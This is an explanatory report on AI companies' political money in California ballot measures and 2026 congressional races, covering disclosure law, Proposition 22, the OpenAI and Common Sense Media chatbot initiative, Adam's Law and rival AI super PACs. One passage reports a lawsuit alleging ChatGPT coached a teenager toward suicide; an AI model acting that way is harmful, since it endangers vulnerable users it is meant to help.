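# AI Companies' Money in Ballot Measures and Election Campaigns: California's Transit Taxes and the 2026 Elections

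## How political money works in California and federal elections, and what must be disclosed

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models became large political donors in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Some of their money went to ballot measures, which are laws, taxes, bonds and constitutional changes that voters approve or reject directly. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave $500,000 to the campaign for a San Francisco parcel tax to fund public transit. A parcel tax is charged on each piece of real property, either as a flat sum or by size, rather than by the property's value. Much larger sums went to groups fighting over AI regulation. The rules for political money depend on who receives it and in which election, and they determine how much voters can find out before voting.

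Four companies matter most here. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT; both are based in San Francisco. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models. Google makes the Gemini models.

Tracking political money requires separating four kinds: company money, founders' and executives' personal money, employees' money, and money from groups that the companies fund. For example, the Fair Political Practices Commission (2026), the state agency that enforces California's campaign finance law, lists the largest donors to the main committee for Proposition 1, a housing bond on the state's November 2026 ballot. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee $500,000 directly. Meta's $602,000 came through a committee it funds, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. Another $1,000,000 came from Building a Better California, whose top donors were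 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, and Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive. Because that $1,000,000 traces back to rich individuals, it does not count as Google's money.

A company can spend money on an election in several ways. It can give to a ballot measure's campaign committee. It can buy advertisements itself as an independent expenditure, which is spending for or against a candidate or measure without coordinating with the campaign it helps. It can also give to a super PAC, a federal political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, or to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may advocate policies and do some election work, usually without publishing its donors' names.

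Companies have limited ways to give directly to candidates. Federal law bars a company from giving its own funds to candidates for Congress or president. The company may instead sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations, largely from the company's managers, and can give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Employees can also give up to $3,500 of their own money per candidate per election in the 2025–2026 cycle. California allows companies to give to candidates for state office, within limits.

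### Why companies may give freely to measures but not to candidates

The difference comes from the US Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Court accepts limits on political contributions mainly to prevent corruption, in which officials trade favors for money. That reasoning doesn't carry over to ballot measures, because they don't elect anyone who could do a donor favors.

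The Court first applied that reasoning to companies in a dispute over a tax. Massachusetts made it a crime for a company to spend money on a ballot question unless the question materially affected its business, and under the statute a question solely about taxing individuals never did. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to campaign in 1976 against an amendment that would have allowed a graduated personal income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute 5–4. It held that speech on a public issue does not lose its protection because the speaker is a company with no proven business stake, and that the risk of corruption in candidate elections is absent from a popular vote on an issue. A company may therefore campaign on a transit tax or an income tax as freely as on a rule about its own products.

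The ruling had two limits. The Court wrote in a footnote that a company's right to speak on issues implied "no comparable right" in campaigns for public office. The justices also noted that Massachusetts had not shown that corporate voices were overwhelming, or even significant, in its referendums, so better evidence might in principle have led to a different result.

Three years after *Bellotti*, which concerned a ban on spending, the U.S. Supreme Court took up a cap on contributions in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981). Berkeley, California, limited contributions to ballot measure committees to $250, and the city's election commission ordered a group opposing rent control to surrender the excess it had accepted. Eight justices found the cap unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that it restrained the right of association, because a wealthy person acting alone could spend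 without limit while people who pooled their money could not. Berkeley already required committees to publish the names of everyone who gave more than $50, twice in the last week of a campaign. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, considered a public filing of names and amounts enough protection.

Justice White, the only dissenter, doubted it and cited figures from earlier campaigns. In a 1978 vote on an oil terminal in Long Beach, Standard Oil of Ohio supplied all $864,568 spent by the committee in favor, while opponents spent $17,721. In 1980 the opponents of a statewide limit on smoking raised more than $2.7 million, most of it in large gifts, against $676,216 for the supporters, and the measure lost. White conceded that nobody could prove that money had bought any particular result, but he argued that large donors could at least block measures they disliked. The majority did not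 dispute the figures, but held that the remedy for one-sided money was to tell voters where it came from.

The majority conceded that committees often weaken this remedy by adopting "seductive names" that hide who is behind them. In 2026, for example, a committee opposing a proposed California tax on billionaires called itself a group of doctors, teachers, small businesses and working families. According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's figures, more than 99 percent of its listed money came from Building a Better California, a committee whose top donor is Brin.

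Federal law still restricted corporate spending in candidate elections. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit corporation that had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton challenged the ban on corporate spending for election-season broadcasts. Five justices struck down the ban. Building on *Bellotti*, they held that government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, and that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, since no candidate has arranged it. The ban on direct corporate gifts to candidates survived, and eight justices upheld the disclosure rules. Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, holding that gifts to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either, which led to the creation of super PACs.

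Critics of *Citizens United* answer that politicians can know who paid for ads that helped them, and be grateful, without having arranged anything with the spender. This objection is weaker for ballot measures, where no officeholder benefits directly. But in both settings the Court relied on disclosure to serve purposes that limits might otherwise have served, so the details of disclosure are important.

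### What California makes campaigns and donors disclose

California requires political committees to disclose their money. Any person or group that receives $2,000 or more in a calendar year to qualify, pass or defeat a measure becomes a ballot measure committee, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *What is a California Ballot Measure Committee* (2020). Most large gifts go to a primarily formed committee, which exists mainly to support or oppose particular measures or candidates in one election. A committee meets that definition if more than 70 percent of its contributions and expenditures are for those measures or candidates, according to the San Francisco Ethics Commission's *November 03, 2026 Election* (2026), an online dashboard of city campaign money. Such a committee may accept gifts of any size for a measure, while a candidate for San Francisco city office may accept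 no more than $500 per donor.

The committee then files its main statement, Form 460, which covers contributions and spending over a fixed period. Form 460 alone would leave large contributions unreported for weeks when campaigns raise the most, so the committee also reports each one on Form 497. Donors and independent spenders have their own forms. The deadlines below come from three Fair Political Practices Commission calendars: *Filing Schedule for Committees Primarily Formed to Support/Oppose Local Measures* (2025), *Filing Schedule for Committees Primarily Formed to Support/Oppose State Measures* (2025) and, for donors, *Filing Schedule for City and County Major Donor and Independent Expenditure Committees* (2025).

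| Report | Who files it | Trigger | Deadline for the November 3, 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 460 | Primarily formed measure committees | Required of all | July 31, September 24 and October 22, 2026; February 1, 2027 |
| Form 497, election period | Recipients and large donors | $1,000 or more from one source, August 5 to November 3 | 24 hours; 48 hours for a recipient of goods or services |
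| Form 497, rest of the year | State measure committees that file electronically | $5,000 or more from one source | 10 business days |
| Form 496 | Independent spenders | $1,000 or more, August 5 to November 3 | 24 hours |
| Form 462 | Independent spenders | $1,000 or more on a measure or candidate | 10 days |
| Form 461 | Major donors, who give $10,000 or more in a calendar year | Gifts or spending in the period | July 31, 2026; February 1, 2027 |
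| Form T10 | State measure committees that have raised $1,000,000 | At least one donor of $10,000 or more | 3 business days; 2 in the last 16 days |

The October 22 statement covers activity only through October 17. Large contributions after that date still appear within 24 hours, but a committee's full account of its spending in the last 17 days of the campaign isn't due until February. A major donor's own summary of its giving from July onward is also due in February. Until then, voters depend on the recipient's filings and the 24-hour reports, but they can usually do without the donor's summary because it largely repeats them.

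San Francisco adds its own rules. According to the San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Committee Reporting Requirements*, a committee that collects signatures for a city measure must file reports twice a month while petitions circulate, by the 20th for money through the 15th and by the 5th for money through the end of the previous month. These reports matter for citizens' initiatives, which qualify through voters' signatures rather than a vote of a legislature or council, because early money often pays for the signatures. A committee that takes $10,000 or more from one business must also file a form about that donor.

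Because few voters read filings, California also requires political advertisements to name major donors. On advertisements about a ballot measure, a committee must list its top three contributors of $50,000 or more, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024). In San Francisco, the threshold is $5,000. The city code (American Legal Publishing) also requires the amount each top donor gave and, if a top donor is itself a committee, the names of that committee's two largest donors of $5,000 or more. City voters tightened these rules in 2019 by passing Proposition F. For committees formed to make independent expenditures, it cut the threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 and added the requirement to name donors' donors, which helps voters see who is behind a committee with an appealing name (San Francisco Ethics Commission, 2024).

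State law requires a similar notice on petitions when a committee pays people to gather signatures. An "Official Top Funders" list must appear on the petition or on a separate sheet that the signer sees. The list includes the committee's name, its three largest contributors of $50,000 or more, the month in which the list is valid and a link to the latest version, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Elections Committee. The California Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, posts sheets that committees submit. The Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026), a January 2026 sheet for an initiative to make local taxes harder to pass, lists the California Business Roundtable and two real estate companies but gives no amounts.

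For statewide measures, committees that have raised $1,000,000 send the regulator a list of their ten largest donors, which the regulator publishes. It tries to update the lists within one business day of new information in the 90 days before an election, and weekly at other times. If a donor is itself a committee, the filing committee also reports that donor's sources of $50,000 or more, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Top Ten Contributor List for State Ballot Measures or Candidates* (2020). The state has no such list for local measures.

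Penalties are modest. Under the state schedule, a late statement costs $10 a day for each of the paper and electronic versions. A failure to file can bring a penalty of $5,000 per violation, which is one percent of a $500,000 contribution. Embarrassment is more likely than the fine to deter a well-known company.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and the donors behind them

Federal law requires a super PAC to name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, but it allows more time than California does. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, and within 24 hours in the final 20 days before an election, so the public learns quickly which candidate the money helped. But the last regular report before the November 2026 election covered only the period through October 14. Super PACs did not have to name donors who gave after that date until the report due on December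 3, a month after the vote. California has no comparable gap for contributions of $1,000 or more to a ballot measure committee, because it requires reports of them within 24 hours.

A 501(c)(4) has to disclose far less to the public. It may campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary purpose. Each year it reports its income and spending to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, but the public version of the return omits donors' names, and since 2020 the agency has not required those names even for its own use. If the group pays for ads for or against federal candidates, it must report the spending and name donors of more than $200 who gave in order to influence federal elections. People who gave for the group's general work stay unnamed. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor. Reporters call this "dark money" because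 its original source is hidden, though the amount is often public.

California is stricter about its own elections. Its rule for "multipurpose organizations" covers groups such as nonprofits, trade associations and federal PACs, but not businesses. According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Multipurpose Organization Reporting Political Spending Fact Sheet* (2020), these groups must register and disclose donors once they spend more than $50,000 on California elections in 12 months, or more than $100,000 in four consecutive calendar years. The threshold falls to $2,000 if donors gave with the understanding that the group might spend their money on California elections.

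The law then sets an order for naming them:

1. The group names donors of $100 or more who gave for political purposes in California, or who knew that it might use their money so.
2. If their gifts do not cover the spending, the group turns to its general fund and works backward from the date of the expenditure, most recent donor first, naming those who gave $1,000 or more, until the gifts add up. Accountants call this "last in, first out".
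3. The group lists itself as the source of anything still unexplained.

In the 90 days before an election, a group that registered because it passed the $50,000 or $100,000 threshold must identify its general-fund donors within three business days of the expenditure. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Form 496 Supplemental Instructions* (2020) give the example of a nonprofit that spends $60,000, with $10,000 from political donors and the rest from general membership dues. It must name both donors and members. In a second example, a nonprofit whose only California payment is $40,000 from general dues does not have to name anyone.

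Under an exemption that matters for companies, a group need not name the source of a restricted gift, one given for limited uses, if its terms rule out election spending. The logic is sound, since the gift itself cannot fund a campaign. But a gift that covers a group's research and salaries frees other money for campaigning, and that effect will not appear in any filing.

### The same $500,000 by two routes

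Suppose a company gives $500,000 on September 10, 2026, to a committee primarily formed to support a San Francisco measure on the November ballot. The committee must file a Form 497 by the next day, giving the company's name, the amount and the date. The company, now a major donor, must file one by then too. The committee must list the gift again in its September 24 statement, along with what it has raised and spent, and the extra city form about business donors is due at the same time. If the gift is among the committee's three largest, the committee's advertisements must show the company's name and the amount. The company's Form 461 is the only one of these filings due after the election.

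Different reporting rules would apply to a gift made in March. If petitions were circulating, the committee would have to report a March 10 contribution by March 20. Without a petition drive, a local committee could in some cases wait until the July 31 statement, three months before the election.

So a voter can learn who gave, how much and to which side, but some donors are harder to find than others. The front page of the San Francisco Ethics Commission's dashboard listed only the five largest donors to city measures. Three days after the election, the fifth-largest had given $750,000, so the page left out every donor who had given $500,000. A voter could find those donors by using the dashboard's contributor search.

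If the company instead gives the same sum on the same day to a 501(c)(4), what voters can learn depends on how the nonprofit uses the money. If it spends the money on lobbying and on issue advertisements that don't urge a vote, no election filing will name the company, before or after November. The nonprofit's tax return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or six months later with an extension, and the public version won't name donors. If the nonprofit passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings will name the nonprofit.

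If the nonprofit instead gives $500,000 to the San Francisco committee on October 1, California's rule applies. If the company gave its money for that campaign, the nonprofit must name it. If the company gave to the general fund, disclosure depends on the order of gifts, because the nonprofit counts back from its most recent donors. Suppose other donors gave $300,000 after the company did, between September 10 and October 1. By October 6, the nonprofit must name those donors for the $300,000 and the company for the remaining $200,000. If the later donors had given $500,000 or more, they would cover the whole contribution and the company would not be named. It would also not be named if it had restricted its gift to non-electoral work.

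A donor can close the disclosure gap by announcing its own gift, as Anthropic did when it gave to Public First Action, a group active in the fight over AI regulation. Voters then rely on the company's own account, and the company chooses when to release it and how to describe the gift's purpose.

### Why published totals count some money twice

The Fair Political Practices Commission's top-ten lists are the easiest place to look up money in a state measure campaign, but their totals can overstate how much went to a particular measure. The commission warns that some committees support or oppose several measures at once, and that nobody can tell how much of a contribution went to each. It therefore lists the full contribution under every one of those measures and marks it with an asterisk.

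The clearest case of double counting is in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* list, a separate page for initiatives that had not yet qualified. One committee of trial lawyers backed two initiatives, and its $43,687,301 appears under both, so the page's total of $115,194,602 includes it twice. Counting it once lowers the total to about $71.5 million. OpenAI's $10,000,000 for an initiative on AI chatbots then makes up 14 percent of the money instead of about 9 percent.

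The same thing happened on the final ballot. A health care union's committee supported Proposition 40 (the billionaire tax) and opposed Propositions 41 and 42. Its $32.4 million is counted under all three, which alone inflates the published $894 million total for all measures by nearly $65 million.

Transfers between allied committees cause a second kind of double counting, which is often not marked with an asterisk. On Proposition 45, about environmental review, one opposing committee passed $9.1 million to another. That money is counted once when donors give it to the first committee and again when that committee passes it on, so at most about $29.5 million of the $38.6 million that the regulator lists against the measure came from outside donors. Similarly, one committee supporting Proposition 1, the housing bond, gave $700,000 to the other. Without that transfer, the listed $8.4 million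 in support falls to $7.7 million.

The lists can also understate campaign totals, because they omit committees that have raised less than $1,000,000 and every donor outside the top ten. One donor's contribution to one committee is therefore a more reliable figure than any campaign total, as long as it is counted only once when it appears under several measures.

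## Technology companies as sponsors of ballot measures, from Uber in 2020 to OpenAI in 2026

California lets anyone who gathers enough signatures put a proposed law before voters, and companies have used this power to write rules for their own industries. The best-known case is Proposition 22, from 2020. The year before, the state had passed Assembly Bill 5, which treated workers as employees unless the company hiring them could show that they were free from its control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade (the "ABC" test). Ride-hailing and delivery companies were unlikely to pass this test, so they would probably have owed their drivers employee benefits. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them, according to CalMatters (2026).

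The law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Supreme Court Upholds App-Based Driver Worker Classification Statute* describes the exemption's conditions. Drivers counted as independent contractors if the companies did not dictate their hours, make them accept particular jobs or stop them from working for competitors. In return, the companies had to guarantee minimum earnings for time spent on jobs and contribute to health insurance for drivers who worked enough hours. The Legislature could amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote, and only in ways that furthered its purpose. Voters approved the measure 58.6 percent to 41.4 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court upholds proposition affirming Uber drivers as independent contractors* (2024).

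Labor unions then challenged the measure in court, citing a provision of the state constitution that gives the Legislature power over workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt on the job. A county court struck the measure down in 2021 and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2023, according to *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22* from CalChamber, the state's main business lobby. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure. The justices put off deciding whether lawmakers could still give drivers workers' compensation without asking voters again, according to *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) on the legal blog At the Lectern.

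### Bargaining with an initiative

An initiative can change the law without ever reaching the ballot. Before 2014, sponsors could not withdraw an initiative once it had qualified, so lawmakers had little reason to negotiate after the signatures were in. Sponsors may now withdraw a qualified initiative up to 131 days before the election. For November 2026, the cutoff was 5 p.m. on June 25, according to Ballotpedia's *Two California tax initiatives targeting personal asset taxes and special tax rules*. A sponsor can therefore pay for enough signatures to qualify a measure and offer to withdraw it if the Legislature passes an acceptable bill in time.

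Both sides have reasons to make a deal. The sponsor avoids an expensive campaign that it might lose. Lawmakers avoid an initiative, which in California they cannot amend without another popular vote unless its text allows them to. They pass an ordinary statute instead, which a later Legislature can revise. The drawback is that only sponsors who can afford to gather the signatures can bargain with the threat of an initiative. In 2026 an initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures to change a statute and 874,641 to change the state constitution.

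Uber made such a bargain in 2026. It sponsored an initiative to limit lawyers' fees and the medical expenses that victims could recover in car accident cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' lobby, responded with an initiative aimed at Uber. Uber set aside $78 million for its campaign and the lawyers raised about $77 million, according to CalMatters (2026). The two sides together spent more than $50 million on television advertising, according to a news article reposted by the California State Senate.

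Uber and the lawyers settled in June. Uber dropped its proposed limit on lawyers' fees and agreed to check drivers' backgrounds every year, rejecting anyone convicted of drunk driving or certain violent crimes in the past seven years. The lawyers accepted limits on medical liens, under which a clinic treats a crash victim and is paid from the eventual settlement. They also accepted a ban on recommending medical providers they have direct ties to. The Legislature approved the resulting bill unanimously, and Newsom signed it within hours (Daily Journal, *Newsom signs rideshare compromise bill, averting costly ballot fight*, 2026). The California Secretary of State (2026) announced the withdrawal of Uber's initiative on June 25.

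Such withdrawals have become common. By Ballotpedia's count, sponsors withdrew six of the 12 initiatives that qualified for the 2024 ballot, the most in any year up to then. In 2026, 14 initiatives had qualified by June 24, but the list certified by the California Secretary of State (2026) a day later contained only nine initiatives, along with five measures from the Legislature. Newsom and other state leaders also negotiated with the sponsors of the billionaire tax, but it stayed on the ballot.

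### Two rival initiatives on children and chatbots

The initiatives on children's use of AI grew out of Newsom's October 2025 veto of Assembly Bill 1064. The bill would have set safety requirements that companies had to meet before offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate humanlike relationships. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis, Newsom called the harmful interactions "abhorrent" but wanted an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", and promised to work on a new bill the next year.

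Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's online safety, sponsored the bill. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the group blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry pressure campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists were among the bill's opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

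Common Sense Media filed an initiative on October 22. It would have barred companies from giving children AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots. It would also have banned smartphones during the school day and let families sue for set amounts when AI or social media products harmed their children.

OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. It would have required chatbots to tell minors that they were talking to AI, and developers to have a protocol for preventing content that encouraged suicide or self-harm. Senate Bill 243, which Newsom had signed that October, already required much the same. Critics called OpenAI's filing an attempt to block stronger protections. They had a reason to think so, because each initiative provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. Even if a majority of voters approved the stricter measure, it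 would have lost if OpenAI's milder one received more votes.

The two sides announced a merger on January 9, 2026. The combined measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, went well beyond OpenAI's first text. As Common Sense Media (2026) described it, companies would have to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to everyone under 18;
- stop their systems from fostering emotional dependence in children or simulating romance with them;
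- offer parental controls, with alerts when a child showed signs of self-harm;
- stop targeting ads at children, and get a parent's consent before selling or sharing their data; and
- assess child safety risks every year and submit to independent audits, with results going to the state attorney general.

Common Sense Media also gave up the smartphone ban and the prohibition on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk in the merger, CalMatters reported. The merger also dropped families' right to sue under the measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

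The merged text was formally an amended version of OpenAI's filing, although Common Sense Media called itself the author. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* reports that the California Secretary of State lists the proponent as Thomas Hiltachk, who had filed the original for OpenAI. An initiative's proponent, not a campaign partner, has the legal power to withdraw it.

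OpenAI pledged $10 million of company money to a campaign group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. State filings show a contribution of the same size. Some of the people and organizations that joined the coalition said they had not known OpenAI was funding it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. OpenAI's name could be found in the state's filings once it reported the contribution, but child safety groups needed to know before they decided whether to support the coalition.

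### What critics objected to

The most detailed criticism came in a February 2026 letter to the chairs of four legislative committees. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for eight child safety and technology accountability groups, made eight objections. Several concerned what families could do after a child was harmed. The measure defined "severe harms" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and only for procedural violations, with penalties of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful.

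The letter also warned that the measure appeared to bar class actions, under any law, over harm AI caused to children. This objection is the most serious because it concerns rights families already had. They could presumably still have sued individually, but large groups of families could not have combined smaller claims. OpenAI stood to benefit directly. By March, at least seven families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group.

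The groups also had good reason to object to the audits' secrecy. Auditors would report to the attorney general, who could publish general findings but not name the companies with dangerous products. Parents choosing a chatbot would therefore learn little from the audits.

Other objections were weaker. The letter argued that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, was probably exempt from the privacy rules. But California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. The letter also suggested that an exemption for business tools might cover ChatGPT, although Common Sense Media had named it as a product the measure would regulate.

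Legislators cared more about who should write the rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bill, welcomed the partnership but said that the Legislature's role had not changed. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote Senate Bill 243, preferred a public process open to everyone with a stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that earlier California disputes over AI bills had gone through the Legislature, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all took positions. This time, OpenAI and a single nonprofit, Common Sense Media, had settled the text between them. John Bennett, who led one of the groups behind the letter, complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Common Sense Media had negotiated without the allies who had lobbied alongside it.

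Padilla also warned that putting the rules in the state constitution would make them hard to update. The measure would have changed only ordinary law, but his concern about updating the rules still applied, because chatbots change quickly and the Legislature could amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote and only in ways consistent with its purposes. Lawmakers could revise a similar bill of their own by a simple majority. The two-thirds requirement was looser than Proposition 22's seven-eighths, and looser than California's default, under which voters must approve any amendment to a ballot measure.

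Common Sense Media, which sponsored the measure with OpenAI, did not directly address the letter's objections, but told KQED that the measure would be the country's strongest and most comprehensive law on young people's AI safety. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, said he would use whatever route got protections into law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that working with a group trusted by parents and lawmakers helped build the trust the company needed for its "societal license to be able to operate".

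Common Sense Media's defense of the measure was reasonable on the duties the measure imposed, since independent audits and age estimation went beyond Senate Bill 243. It was much less convincing on remedies, which were weaker in the merged text than in the group's original proposal and, for class actions, apparently weaker than under existing law.

### How the initiative ended

The campaign never put the merged measure on the ballot. The state cleared it for signature gathering on February 10, and the Secretary of State recommended submitting signatures by April 17 to leave time for verification by sampling before the June 25 deadline. That gave the campaign 66 days to collect 546,651 valid signatures, or more than 8,000 a day. It paused the effort after meeting with opponents in February and turned to talks with the Legislature, according to the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI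 Coalition*, which cites the San Francisco Standard.

In March, EPIC and other opponents asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative rather than just pause it, arguing that a company with its record "does not get to write the rules". OpenAI's proponent did not formally withdraw it, and the Secretary of State's office recorded it as failed on August 21, a day after the signature deadline. Common Sense Media's original initiative had failed on July 7.

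By then both sponsors had turned to legislation. On March 26 Common Sense Media endorsed a new proposal from Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). According to Wicks's office (2026), an April version would have let people sue over violations. Business groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, but said in their letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), that they preferred it to the ballot initiatives because it kept the issue in the Legislature.

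OpenAI endorsed the bill, Senate Bill 1119, on August 31, the day it passed. Chief executive Sam Altman had tried to speak with Newsom about it the week before, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), which cites Politico. Newsom signed the bill on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025. His parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to do it.

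Adam's Law keeps much of the initiative's approach, including age checks, parental controls, independent audits and limits on advertising to children. It goes further on harm, since companies can be liable for failing to take reasonable measures against chatbot interactions that damage users' mental health (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). They must guard against outputs such as romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from family and friends.

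OpenAI still got some of what it wanted. In the company's own account, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praised the law for treating AI differently from social media and for preserving responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations. Forlini reported that Anthropic avoided having to follow the law because it does not allow users under 18. That exemption is reasonable if Anthropic does keep minors out, but Anthropic was also bargaining over a rule for its own product.

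It is hard to establish whether the initiative helped produce the law. OpenAI said the law built partly on its work on the initiative, and the overlap between the two texts supports that. But Newsom had promised a new bill weeks before OpenAI filed anything. OpenAI also had a much weaker bargaining position than Uber, which had a qualified measure to trade until the governor signed its deal. OpenAI's initiative had lapsed before lawmakers voted on Adam's Law. If the company had hoped to use the initiative to limit liability to physical harm, it failed.

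### Initiatives aimed at OpenAI's restructuring

Other sponsors tried to use the initiative process against OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and sought to restructure its business. In October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced concessions from OpenAI meant to keep charitable assets serving their intended purpose and to prioritize safety, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*. Some critics wanted stronger controls, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed an initiative to create a state board that could reverse nonprofits' conversions into for-profit companies, including those made since January 1, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

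The Secretary of State lists a measure on the same subject from Poornima Ramarao, which would have required converted organizations to get a board's approval before materially expanding the capabilities of advanced AI. It failed on August 14 for lack of signatures. Alexander Oldham filed two more initiatives, one for a commission to license AI companies and another for a commission to approve their plans for serving the public interest. Neither reached the November ballot. Oldham withdrew the second in February, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

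### Writing one's own rules and paying for a public service

When a company sponsors rules for its own product, it helps choose the definitions that determine its legal duties. The central definition was who counted as an employee in Proposition 22 and what counted as severe harm in the AI initiative. Voters can only accept or reject the whole text, and the company with the most to gain often pays for the campaign that explains it to them. A company may know its product better than lawmakers do, and may accept useful new duties, as OpenAI did with audits. But it also has a financial reason to narrow the remedies, and voters are less likely to notice narrowed remedies than a promise to protect children.

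San Francisco's transit tax, which OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to support, does not regulate AI or change what either company owes its users. Better transit may help the companies by easing their employees' commutes, but it would also help other employers and residents. The companies may also gain goodwill among officials who will later vote on AI rules. Lehane's remark about a "societal license" shows that OpenAI values public trust, which a gift to a popular cause can help build. Any gain in goodwill or trust depends on how officials and voters respond, whereas Proposition 22 gave its sponsors a legal exemption as soon as it took effect.

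## The contest over AI regulation: Leading the Future and Public First Action, August 2025 to November 2026

AI donors put far more money into races for Congress than into San Francisco's transit tax. The main issue was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. By 2026 several states required AI developers to disclose more about the safety of their models. Congress could cancel those rules, with or without replacing them with a national standard. Two networks of political groups formed to influence who would make that choice, and both backed Democrats and Republicans.

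Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It consists of a main super PAC and several affiliates. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Building the Future, added later, promotes data centers. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, told CNBC that lawmakers had to settle the rules urgently because AI was still new but spreading fast.

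Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, formed in response and works with three super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First, is the lead committee, according to the spending tracker of Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

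Public First Action opposes preempting state AI laws unless Congress also passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*. It also supports more public disclosure by AI companies about their work, export controls on AI chips, and regulation of severe risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. Leading the Future supported preemption without an equivalent federal standard, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how strict a federal law must be before it overrides state laws.

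### Whether Anthropic's preferred rules would hurt smaller rivals

Leading the Future's side argues that regulation entrenches large companies and helps China, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics. The first claim rests on fixed costs. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small developer's revenue. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, the rules would shield them from competition. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules meant to control an industry come to serve it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture.

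Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month that startups were among the company's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported an exemption from California's AI transparency law for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for stricter rules, arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, ultimately, slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Developers of such models, including Anthropic, would have to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

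Amodei's reply is convincing for startups that build products on other companies' models, since such rules would require little or nothing of them. But a developer trying to catch up with Anthropic could train a model risky enough to fall under the rules while earning far less than Anthropic does, which makes his reply less convincing in that case.

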